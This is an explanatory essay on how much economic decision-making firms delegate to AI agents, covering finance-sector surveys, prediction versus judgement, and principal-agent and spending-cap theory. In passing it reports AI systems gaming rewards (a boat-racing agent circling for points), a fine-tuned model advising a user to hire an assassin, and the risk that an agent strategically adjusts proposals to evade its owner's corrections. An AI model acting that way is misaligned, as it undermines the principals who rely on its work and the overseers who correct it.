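# Human Judgement and Oversight When AI Agents Make Strategic Economic Decisions

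## Which economic decisions software agents make, and what people still do

Software now makes many of the small economic decisions that clerks, traders and shop managers used to make. It changes prices in online shops, places orders on stock exchanges, and has begun to bargain and shop on people's behalf. Much of this software follows fixed rules written by a programmer. By contrast, an AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Most recent agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an agent typically breaks its goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases, checks the results and revises its approach.

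An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Delegation means giving the agent the power to choose, with or without limits, and its discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking. Oversight is any means by which people watch, approve, correct or stop the agent.

### A price that a rival will answer

A thermostat and a stock-reorder rule both make decisions without an opponent trying to outguess them. The thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. The reorder rule, for example, orders 50 more kettles when fewer than 20 remain on the shelf. Demand may differ from what the shop expects, but customers aren't choosing what to buy to outwit the rule.

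A price is different, because a rival can answer it. Economists call such a choice strategic: its payoff depends on what other decision-makers choose, so each of them must anticipate the others. Take a retailer that pays £20 for a kettle and sells it for £30, with one rival selling the same kettle at the same price. (The retailer is imaginary, and so are all its figures.) Each shop sells 100 kettles a week. The owner is thinking about a cut to £27. If the rival stays at £30, the retailer would sell 160 a week and the rival 50; if both charge £27, each would sell 110. The weekly profits look like this:

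| | Rival charges £30 | Rival charges £27 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer charges £30 | £1,000 each | Retailer £500, rival £1,120 |
| Retailer charges £27 | Retailer £1,120, rival £500 | £770 each |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no decision-maker can gain by changing only their own. If each shop had to set its price for the week without seeing the other's, the only equilibrium here would be for both to charge £27, although they would both earn more if both charged £30.

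In practice the rival will see the cut, perhaps within minutes, and the owner has to guess how it will respond. Suppose the rival stays at £30 unless the retailer changes its price first, and let *p* be the chance that it matches a cut. Cutting then earns an average of 1,120 − 350*p* pounds a week, against £1,000 for leaving the price alone, so the cut is more profitable only if *p* is below about 34%. The owner can't determine *p* from the retailer's own sales records, because it depends on the rival's manager or software.

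### Six jobs in one decision

Now let the retailer hand its prices to an agent. The decision about the kettle turns out to contain six jobs:

- Set the goal. The owner wants profit over the year, and would also give up some of it to avoid a reputation for raising the price of heaters in a cold week. Working out how much each possible outcome is worth is what economists of AI call judgement.
- Forecast. Someone, or something, puts a number on the chance that the rival matches the cut.
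- Choose between £27 and £30.
- Approve. A manager agrees to the new price before it goes live, or refuses.
- Watch. After the change somebody follows prices and sales and can step in, either with an override, which replaces the agent's price with a person's, or with a kill switch, which stops the agent altogether.
- Answer for the result. If the kettles sell below cost all weekend, or a competition authority writes to ask how the shop arrived at its prices, somebody has to reply.

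In a corner shop, one person sets the goal, forecasts, chooses, approves and monitors in half a minute, without noticing that these are separate jobs. Software allows them to be divided. An agent can easily take over forecasting and choosing, and either a person or a second program can approve and monitor. Setting the goal can be handed over only partly. An agent told to raise profit may pick its own intermediate targets, but the owner gave it that instruction.

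People still have to answer for the results of an agent's decisions, because an agent has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose, but they disagree about who should be responsible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked regulators and financial firms about accountability for AI. Among regulators, 38% placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms. Another 35% of firms preferred to settle the matter case by case.

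### Four degrees of delegation

The owner can hand over more or less of this work. At the lowest degree, the agent only advises. A screen shows a suggested price of £27 and a 30% chance that the rival matches it, and the manager decides what price to enter. The next degree is prior approval, where the agent prepares the price change but waits for a person to agree. Under monitoring, the agent may change prices without asking if it stays within limits, say between £24 and £33 and by no more than 5% in a day, while the manager watches and may step in. At the highest degree, the agent acts unwatched, and the owner learns the results from the monthly accounts.

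| Degree | Who forecasts | Who chooses | Who approves | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advises | Agent, with the manager free to disagree | Manager | No separate step | Manager |
| Agent acts after prior approval | Agent | Agent proposes | Manager, for each change | Manager |
| Agent acts within limits under monitoring | Agent | Agent | Manager, for the limits only | Manager |
| Agent acts unwatched | Agent | Agent | Nobody | Nobody |

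In every row, the owner sets the goal and is responsible for the result. Either a person or an agent can do the work in between. Under monitoring, people still give approval, but they give it earlier. For example, somebody decided on Monday that £24 was a sensible price floor, without knowing what the rival would do on Thursday, and that floor limits every price the agent sets in between.

This is why "a human in the loop" can describe such different arrangements. Strictly, the phrase means prior approval, and "a human on the loop" means monitoring, but people use both terms loosely, and even prior approval can vary widely. One manager might get five price proposals each morning, know the rival personally, and turn down two of them. Another might get 4,000 proposals in an eight-hour day, or about seven seconds for each, and have a button that accepts them all. A third might see only changes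 of more than 10%, while smaller ones take effect automatically. All three shops could truthfully report that a person approves prices, though it would be odd to say that the second manager was deciding anything.

The lowest degree is similarly ambiguous. If the manager types in the suggested price every time, the agent is in effect choosing the price, even if that is formally the manager's job.

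### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

For many years, people have let programs with fixed rules place orders on exchanges and reprice goods online within limits. Nobody approves each order or price, because nobody could keep up. Surveys about AI agents mostly cover newer agents built on language models, so a low figure for their use does not mean that people are placing trades by hand.

Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* (2026) put the share of finance firms "already using agentic AI" at 52%. That figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and includes the 29% of firms that were still piloting agents. The Cambridge researchers surveyed 352 firms that chose to take part between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs, younger firms built around financial technology, which were more likely than traditional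 institutions to be using or piloting agents (57% against 45%). A fairer reading is that 23% of a self-selected and fairly enthusiastic group had agents at work beyond the trial stage at the start of 2026. A separate survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Cambridge researchers cite, found a similar share, with 21% of financial institutions running agents in production.

None of this shows what the agents were allowed to decide. The Cambridge figures, which cover AI of every kind, including older statistical methods, are highest for back-office work. About 79% of firms were at least piloting AI for process automation, compared with roughly 40% for "trading and portfolio intelligence". Even the trading category probably includes a good deal of software that helps analysts but never places orders.

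Better evidence on autonomy comes from the UK. The country's central bank and its Financial Conduct Authority published the fourth of their joint surveys, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

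- 80% used agents to support people's decisions;
- 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person's approval for certain actions;
- 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms.

These categories only roughly match the four degrees of delegation. The regulators' list appears to run from less autonomy to more, and it places an agent that must sometimes ask for approval above one that follows predefined rules and never has to ask. This order makes sense if the agent that sometimes asks has wide discretion the rest of the time. It also means that readers cannot take the 22% as the share of firms where a person approves everything an agent does.

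No more than 9% of the firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The most common uses were coding and office productivity. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report of 13 November, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

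In the UK regulators' 2024 survey, as The Stack reported, one in 50 uses of AI also involved fully autonomous decision-making. That figure is a share of use cases, while the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing has changed. A firm with one autonomous system among 200 would count fully in the 2026 figure and hardly at all in the 2024 one.

Traders seem to expect slow change. St. Clair (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that they point to the risk of an agent going rogue and to the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in whether software replaces them, so this is better evidence of how trading desks feel than of what agents can do. Lyudvig (2026) reported a week later, in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, that nearly half of the firms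 in another survey had generative AI in production, but that autonomy was still limited.

*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, July 2026) describes major US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. This need not contradict the UK figures, since an agent can work on a trading desk without the power to trade. Part of the difficulty is that AI adoption has no clear definition. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking banks' adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" for that reason, and because there is no good way to measure the return.

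Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum on 30 June that consumers and merchants had so far used shopping agents mainly for recommendations, with people still completing the purchase. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that trading firms similarly kept autonomous AI mostly to lower-risk work such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were already working to automate the final step of a purchase.

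In late 2026, language-model agents in finance commonly helped people make decisions but rarely made the decisions themselves. It is less clear whether the people around them were well placed to oversee them. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full UK survey had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Many of those systems come from outside suppliers. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. Even when a person makes the final decision, there may be nobody at the firm who can explain the forecast behind it.

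### Two reasons to involve a person

Breeden thought that having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". If she is right, principals will have to choose which actions get a person's attention, and that choice depends on why they want a person involved.

One reason is that a person may improve the outcome. The retailer's manager might rightly refuse the price cut after hearing that the rival is closing next month, which no price feed would show. But the manager might also override a good price out of habit or nerves. When does a person's involvement make the result better or worse?

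The other reason is that the owner may want somebody who can explain the shop's prices to an angry customer or a regulator, or may not want to run a business whose decisions are all made elsewhere. These can be good grounds for keeping the right to override, even if every override loses a little money. When do people want a human decision for such reasons, and how much are they willing to pay for it?

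## Prediction and judgement as separate inputs to a decision

A manager who overrides an agent's price can improve it only by using information the agent lacks. That may be a fact about the market, such as a rival's plan to close next month, or about the owner, such as how much profit she would give up to avoid laying anyone off. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build a theory of AI on this difference in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that demand will be strong, and treat judgement, the valuing of outcomes, as a separate input. Their best-known claim is that machines make human judgement more valuable by lowering the cost of prediction. Their models support this only under some conditions, which matter for deciding where to put a person.

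### The payoff that somebody has to work out

In the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, a decision-maker picks an action *x* and receives a payoff *u(x, θ)* that also depends on the state of the world, *θ*. A forecast improves the estimated probability of each state, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. This account treats the function *u* as already known. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, judgement is the work of discovering the payoff of a risky action in each state, which takes time and effort.

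One example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank would refuse a payment it knew was fraudulent and approve one it knew was honest. But if software estimates a 5% chance of fraud, the bank has to decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying for a fraud, and more data on fraud won't settle that.

A numerical example can show when this work is worth doing. Suppose the imaginary retailer is pricing heaters for the winter, with made-up figures in thousands of pounds. A safe price earns 0. A bold, higher price earns 10 if demand is strong and loses X if it is weak. X is 10 if the owner minds only the lost money, and 40 if she finds, on reflection, that she would pay another 30 to avoid the layoffs a bad winter would bring. Until she thinks it through, the two values are equally likely.

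| Chance of strong demand | Bold price, X unknown | Bold price if X is 10 | Bold price if X is 40 | Gain from knowing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −7.5 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 4 | −5 | 2 |
| 95% | 8.25 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |

When the chance of strong demand is 70%, an owner who hasn't thought about X keeps the safe price, because the bold one loses 0.5 on average. If she does think about X, half the time she finds that it is 10, switches to the bold price and gains 4, so thinking is worth 2. At 50% she has no reason to switch whatever X is, and at 95% she should choose the bold price whatever X is. Knowing X is worth something only when the chance of strong demand is between 50% and 80%.

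The value of judgement can rise and then fall as prediction improves. Suppose she starts at 50%, where judgement is worth nothing, and buys a better forecast. A fairly good forecaster will tell her either 70% or 30%, with equal chances, and judgement is then worth 2 half the time, or 1 on average. An excellent forecaster will tell her either 95% or 5%, and judgement is again worth nothing.

The value of judgement falls to zero here because the owner is unsure only about how bad the weak-demand outcome would be, and a near-perfect forecast lets her avoid that outcome however bad it is. In the Toronto model she might be unsure about the payoff in every state, so even with a perfect forecast she would still have to judge which action was best. How better prediction affects the value of judgement therefore depends a good deal on which payoffs the decision-maker is unsure about.

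### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, make the popular argument that human judgement matters more as AI drives the cost of prediction towards zero, because only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. This requires four things. First, AI has to amount to a fall in the price of prediction. Second, judgement has to be a complement to prediction rather than a substitute, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, as cheap printers do for ink. Third, people have to be the only suppliers of judgement. Fourth, for the conclusion to reassure workers, the extra value has to reach the people who now do the judging.

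The description of AI as cheap prediction fits a fraud detector well, but a language model less well. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb says that he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and that the underlying technology is still computational statistics. That seems right about how the tools work, but an agent that drafts a pricing plan and picks its own intermediate targets handles more of the decision than a fraud detector does, even if it works by predicting one word after another.

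In the 2019 model, prediction and judgement can be complements or substitutes, depending on how quickly the decision-maker thinks. Each period of thought has some chance of revealing the payoff in one state, and delay reduces the value of the decision. Without a forecast, a slow thinker considers one state at most, while a quick thinker who finds that the risky action suits one state goes on to consider the other. With a forecast, both need to think only about the state that will occur. For the slow thinker, prediction and judgement are complements, because the forecast stops her wasting effort on a state that never arises. For the quick thinker they are substitutes, because much of the advantage of thinking quickly was being able to consider both states, which is no longer necessary. The chapter's introduction describes the two as complements "as long as judgment isn't too difficult", which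 is true but leaves out the quick thinker.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) reaches a more practical result by separating hidden opportunities from hidden costs. Consider another imaginary bold price that earns 10 if demand is strong and loses 25 if it is weak, at even odds. With no forecast, the shop keeps its safe price. Now suppose a manager notices that a department store would stock the heater as a luxury item, adding 20 to the payoff when demand is strong. The bold price now earns 2.5 on average, so noticing the opportunity changes the decision for the better. If the manager had instead noticed a hidden cost of 20, perhaps because regular customers would resent the bold price, the decision would not have changed, because the shop was already keeping its safe price.

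A perfect forecast reverses this. When it shows strong demand, the shop chooses the bold action without any help, and the department store is good news that doesn't change the choice. But the resentful customers turn a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, which the shop avoids if a manager spots them in time. As prediction improves, then, the most useful person is the one who can see why a promising action is a mistake. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone designing oversight, because it favours people who can stop an agent over people who urge it on.

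*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) revises the claim again. It distinguishes payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that something could be improved. In the model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable. It makes payoff judgement more valuable only if it raises the rate of success, and it may not, because people with a good tool put in less effort of their own. A doctor with diagnostic software might relax so much that diagnoses get worse, which would make skill at choosing treatments less valuable.

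Little evidence separates these skills. The closest that Agrawal and colleagues find is a 2024 experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen competitors in a university debating contest. Weaker debaters gained in clarity, while stronger ones gained in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as execution and the rest as judgement. That's plausible, but the experiment didn't measure judgement, and debating is quite different from setting prices.

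Even where judgement becomes more valuable, people may not use it. In the 2018 paper, a manager who watches more kinds of decision gets worse at judging each one. The manager therefore does best to concentrate on the decisions where judgement matters most and leave the rest to the machine's forecast, including some that the manager would have improved. Agrawal and colleagues say the machine then has "real authority" over the decisions left to it, while the manager keeps formal authority over all of them.

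### Can a machine take over the judging?

The 2019 chapter assumes, rather than shows, that only people can judge. Its justification is that, apart from some rudimentary experiments, AI had no way at the time to work out a person's preferences. Much has changed since then, and even the chapter recognised how the assumption might fail.

Each time a manager overrides a recommended price because of a hidden cost, the machine gains a training example. With enough examples, it can learn when such costs arise and stop recommending the price. Agrawal and colleagues accept that prediction would then have replaced judgement, but they name three obstacles. Some events are too rare to learn from, privacy makes some data unavailable, and workers who suspect that they are training their replacement have a reason to sabotage the training. On the podcast, Goldfarb again grants that a machine with enough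 data can learn to predict judgement, a point he credits to Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*. He adds that tastes change, and that nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, replies that humans have that problem too, and Goldfarb agrees.

These obstacles are smaller for frequent decisions. A shop that reviews thousands of prices a day will produce plenty of overrides for an AI to learn from, but its owner may decide only once whether to open a branch abroad. AI that learns from past choices should therefore take over everyday judgement long before it can do the same for rare, large decisions.

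A choice depends on both a forecast and a valuation. Suppose the agent puts the chance of strong demand at 70%, and the owner refuses the bold heater price. She may dread the layoffs, so that X is 40. Or X may be only 10 and she privately thinks the chance is 40%, in which case she should also refuse. An agent that learns only from her refusals can't tell these cases apart, and may go on treating her pessimism about last winter's demand as a deep preference.

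Another way to automate judgement is to write it down as rules. Agrawal and colleagues point out that driverless cars became possible partly because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation once software can recognise the situation. They speculate that software might handle the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and the unpredictable ones, where nobody can do better than a default. People would handle the cases in between, which are too unusual for anyone to have written a rule but predictable enough to be worth thinking through. Others could then study those decisions and turn them into new rules, so the set of cases left to people would change over time.

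Goldfarb says on the podcast that people still hold the judgement once it is built into software, though often different people. A firm that picks an AI supplier hands over part of its judgement about what matters, so he advises firms to decide how they will measure success before talking to one. He describes a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears 20 or more sales pitches a week. The manager picks one or two, knowing which decisions colleagues will hand over and which they will fight to keep. The companies that build the models also exercise judgement when they decide which of the models' failings are worth fixing. In the extreme case, Goldfarb says, a few players have "extraordinary power because AI scales their judgment".

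This reply preserves the claim that judgement is human, but it weakens the optimistic version of the argument. If pricing software used by 5,000 shops applies one designer's ranking of profit against goodwill, judgement becomes very valuable to the designer, while the shops' managers have less of it to exercise.

The 2025 paper offers a different defence, which is that judgement loses flexibility when a designer has to fix it in advance. In a hypothetical example using the paper's formula, a person with a good tool has an 80% chance of spotting each further improvement to a pricing plan and stops at the first failure, so she finds four on average. An automated system nine-tenths as good, with a 72% chance each time, finds about 2.6. Even a small loss of flexibility adds up, and the system has to be cheaper or more reliable to make up for it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools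 may make full automation less attractive by making the flexible person more productive.

That conclusion follows only if the tool improves while the automated system's judgement does not, which seems unlikely because the same advances go into both. The paper also assumes that automated judgement can at best equal a person's. An agent built on a language model can change its approach halfway through a task, so "fixed in advance" describes it less well than a fraud detector from 2019.

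A model could also predict what its principal would want, and its predictions needn't be perfect to be useful. In the heater example, with a 70% chance of strong demand, asking the owner about X was worth 2. If an agent that knows her well is 90% sure that X is 40, asking her is worth only 0.4. If her time costs 1, the agent should no longer ask. Better prediction of the principal therefore reduces the number of questions worth asking, even though every payoff is still hers.

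Goldfarb thinks that machines meant to serve people will always need people in one respect, because the wants they serve are human. He also notes that much of what people want is implicit, and he doesn't know whether machines will be able to infer it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every case, and treat some gap between what people want and what their agents choose as inevitable. Designers therefore have to decide when an agent should fill the gap itself and when it should defer. Hadfield and Koh also doubt that anyone knows enough about how language models behave to trust them with this. One experiment found that models choose much as a textbook economic agent would, but later work has challenged the idea that their preferences are stable.

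An agent's wrong guess about what its owner wants matters more when other agents make the same one. If shopping agents misjudge their owners in unrelated ways, the mistakes roughly cancel across a large market. If they all lean towards the same marketplace, Hadfield and Koh warn, prices may stop reflecting what people want. An owner who corrects her agent's idea of her tastes helps herself, but she can't fix a bias that millions of other agents share. Being able to predict what a principal would choose also doesn't give an agent the right to make that choice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that the authority to set and revise a system's goals must trace back to people, even where software does all the checking.

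### Cases where the line blurs

Under the authors' definitions, a new product with no sales history is mostly a problem of prediction, even though it seems to call for human judgement. Seth Benzell, the podcast's other host, raised a similar case: umbrellas in the street had always meant rain, until protesters in Hong Kong started carrying them. He suggested that a person would notice the change of context sooner than a machine. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. He said judgement is deciding whether a wrong forecast would do enough harm to justify going outside to look, or running the sprinklers despite the forecast of rain.

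By the same reasoning, a buyer who guesses that a new heater will sell like last year's fan is making a prediction, however good the guess. The owner exercises judgement when she decides how many unsold heaters she is willing to risk. But the 2018 paper lists "the drawing of analogies for unfamiliar situations" as an example of judgement, and the buyer's guess is such an analogy. Goldfarb's later position separates prediction from judgement more clearly. It also leaves less to human judgement, because better machines may take over any skill that counts as prediction.

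The trade-off between profit and reputation has one part that can be forecast and another that depends on what the owner values. Suppose that raising heater prices in a cold week would earn a shop an extra £2,000 but later cost it £1,500 in business from angry customers. If the owner cares about reputation only for the sales it brings, a good enough forecast settles the matter, and she should raise the price. If she would give up the remaining £500 to avoid running the sort of shop that does this, no sales forecast will reveal that preference, and she may not know it herself until the cold week comes.

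Prediction and judgement are hardest to separate when the prediction is about a rival's intentions. The owner's decision whether to cut the price of the kettle depended on the chance that the rival would match the cut. Matching earns the rival £770 a week, against £500 for holding its price, so a rival who cares only about that week's profit will match. To forecast the response, the owner has to predict the judgement of the rival's manager, who may also care about something else, such as avoiding a price war.

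The prediction can also depend on the owner's values. If the rival learns that she values market share above this year's profit, it may decide against a fight, which lowers the chance of a match. In the 2019 model, by contrast, the chance of each state is the same whatever the decision-maker wants or does. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a single agent and leave settings with other players to later research. In a strategic decision, an owner can't safely buy a forecast from one supplier and work out her values separately, because the forecast may be wrong as soon as the rival finds out what she wants.

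## Delegating to software as a principal–agent problem

An owner who lets a software agent set her prices has to trust it to make the forecasts and some of the value judgements, because she doesn't have time to redo them for every price. Economists call this the principal–agent problem and have studied it for half a century, mostly with people as the agents. Much of their theory is about how to pay the agent, which is little help with software. The parts about how much power to delegate, and about what happens in situations the instructions don't cover, are more useful.

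### What the owner can't see

Suppose the imaginary retailer hires a manager for a second branch. The owner can't tell how good he is before she hires him, and afterwards she can't tell whether poor sales came from the weather or from his lack of effort. He also has aims of his own, such as a bigger staff and an easy life. Hidden information and hidden effort do harm mainly because his aims differ from hers. A manager who wanted exactly what she wants would tell her everything he knew and work as hard as she would like.

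One solution is for the owner to sell the manager the business. If he pays her £60,000 a year for the branch and keeps whatever it earns, he bears the whole cost of his own lunches. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that this can fully align the two sides, but only if the agent has the money and doesn't mind the risk. Most managers lack the money and dislike the risk, so owners usually settle for a contract that gives the manager some reason to work and leaves the owner some of the profit.

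Much of this changes when the agent is software. It draws no wage and takes no breaks. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers can, at least in principle, build an agent with no reason to shirk. The owner can also run the agent on last year's orders, change one instruction and run it again, which a human manager would not tolerate. Once she finds a version that works, she can copy it to 20 branches.

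Delegating to software does not easily remove the problem of hidden information. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) notes that a buyer may struggle to find out beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and afterwards whether it did the job well. Testing is particularly limited for strategic decisions because last year's records show how the rival responded to the old manager's prices, and the rival may respond quite differently to the agent's.

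An AI agent's aims can also differ from those of the person it works for, though they have a different source from a human manager's. A manager brings his aims to the job, while an AI agent gets its aims from training and instructions. Models are trained to score well on some objective, but Hadfield and Koh warn that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security holes. Although nobody had given it such an aim, the model then advised a user who was having trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do.

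### Where instructions run out

A complete contract would specify what the agent must do and what the agent receives in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

Contracts have gaps like this for several reasons. Nobody can think of everything, and careful drafting takes time. Some conditions are impossible to prove in court. Sometimes the two sides leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nearly all of these reasons also apply to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. Designers overlook cases, run out of time, or want something they can't express in a form the system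 can learn. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to score in advance.

Gaps in a contract do less harm when the agent is a person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job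 or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap with what lawyers call implied terms. They also give a human agent implied authority to do what she "reasonably understands" the task to need, as Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025).

Adding a rule such as "disturb as little as possible" to the robot's instructions would not help much. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody would care about a vase in the robot's path, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can look up the norms of the place where they are working, as the human carrier does.

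The robot example dates from 2016. An agent built on a current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and would probably avoid this one. That is progress, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. The agent may have learned that customers resent a price rise in a cold week, but if it has also been told to raise profit, it still has to decide whether its owner would put goodwill or profit first.

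Rewarding only what is easy to measure makes this worse. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for one task can harm performance on another that nobody can measure. Their example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell, is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and so neglects creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better, even though test scores are available. Economists found the same problem in car repair shops, where rewarding mechanics for each completed repair leads them to invent faults.

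For people, the difficulty arises mostly because time is limited, and an hour spent on test practice is taken from something else. A tireless agent can attend to everything, but a single action may still serve one aim at the expense of another. If the retailer scores her agent on each week's margin, it will refuse a £30 refund to a customer who would have spent £200 in the spring. Holmström and Milgrom would advise her to put less weight on the margin or leave it out of the score. That works with teachers because something else, such as professional pride, guides them when the bonus is removed. A software agent would instead rely on whatever tendencies it acquired in training, and its owner may not know what those are.

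Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a different remedy, which amounts to selling the business to the software. The owner scores the software on the wider results she cares about, such as repeat custom and complaints, as well as on margin. This should help, but those results arrive months later and have many causes, so it is hard to tell from them whether a particular day's price was right.

### How large a spending limit?

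An owner who can't fully correct an agent's aims can still restrict its choices. Holmström studied this in the late 1970s, in a model where the principal decides which actions to allow. The model involves no pay, so it fits software well. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the standard version. The right action, *θ*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the action and *θ*, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent has the same kind of loss but aims for *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias.

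Suppose the action is the shop's monthly spending on stock, with 0 meaning nothing and 1 meaning £100,000. A bias of 0.1 means that the agent's preferred spending is always £10,000 too high.

With no limit, the agent is always off by *b*, so the expected loss is *b*², or 0.010. If the owner decides without the agent's information, her best guess is 0.5 and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating with no limit therefore cuts her expected loss by a factor of about eight, despite the agent's bias.

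Now add a cap, *c*. The agent spends *θ* + *b* until that reaches the cap, and spends *c* from then on. The owner's expected loss becomes

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3

The first term covers months when the agent stays under the cap, and the second covers months when it hits the cap. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. So the best cap is 0.9, or £90,000, and the expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087.

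The agent hits a £90,000 limit whenever the right amount is above £80,000. In those months, the owner learns only that the right amount is between £80,000 and £100,000, so her best guess is £90,000. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule, which is to set the cap at the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had hit it.

| Bias | Loss with no cap | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss if the owner decides alone |
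|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A cap helps little when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.1, it removes 13% of the loss, whereas halving the bias would remove 75% without any cap. At 0.3, the cap matters much more, because an owner who couldn't impose one would do better to decide for herself. At 0.5, the best cap equals her own uninformed guess, so delegating no longer has any benefit.

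Kleiner notes that economists have used this result to explain managers' spending caps, price ceilings for monopolies and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. It depends on some conditions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that allowing one unbroken range of actions is best when the two sides' aims are close enough. Anesi and Seidmann find that when only a few situations are possible, the principal should also forbid some compromises in the middle. They compare this to telling jurors who are unsure about a murder that they may not settle on manslaughter. And an owner who doesn't know which way her agent errs needs a limit at each end, like the £24 and £33 that bounded the kettle price. (A limit that a rival can see also works as a commitment, which can be useful in its own right.)

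An owner can't correct a human buyer's overshoot by taking £10,000 off the figure he proposes, because he will expect the deduction and ask for £10,000 more. Anesi and Seidmann point out that no other scheme beats the best set of permitted actions in this model. But that assumes the agent responds strategically. If the owner can test her software on 1,000 past months and finds that it overshoots by £10,000 each time, she can subtract the £10,000 and reduce her loss to zero. This is probably the largest advantage that software has over an employee in the theory, but it is fragile. The overshoot has to stay the same in new conditions, and the agent mustn't adjust its proposals to the deduction, which an agent with access to the firm's emails might well do.

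More often, the owner won't know the agent's bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, studies a principal who is unsure of the agent's aims and can't use payments to influence it, which describes most buyers of AI agents. If she minds large errors enough, she should set the same cap for every agent. If she minds them less, she does better by offering a choice of terms, so that agents with different aims choose different ones.

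### The right to overrule

A cap works without anybody watching, whereas prior approval relies on the principal's right to refuse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's own choice carried out. A principal who lacks the information to overrule a proposal has formal authority but little real authority.

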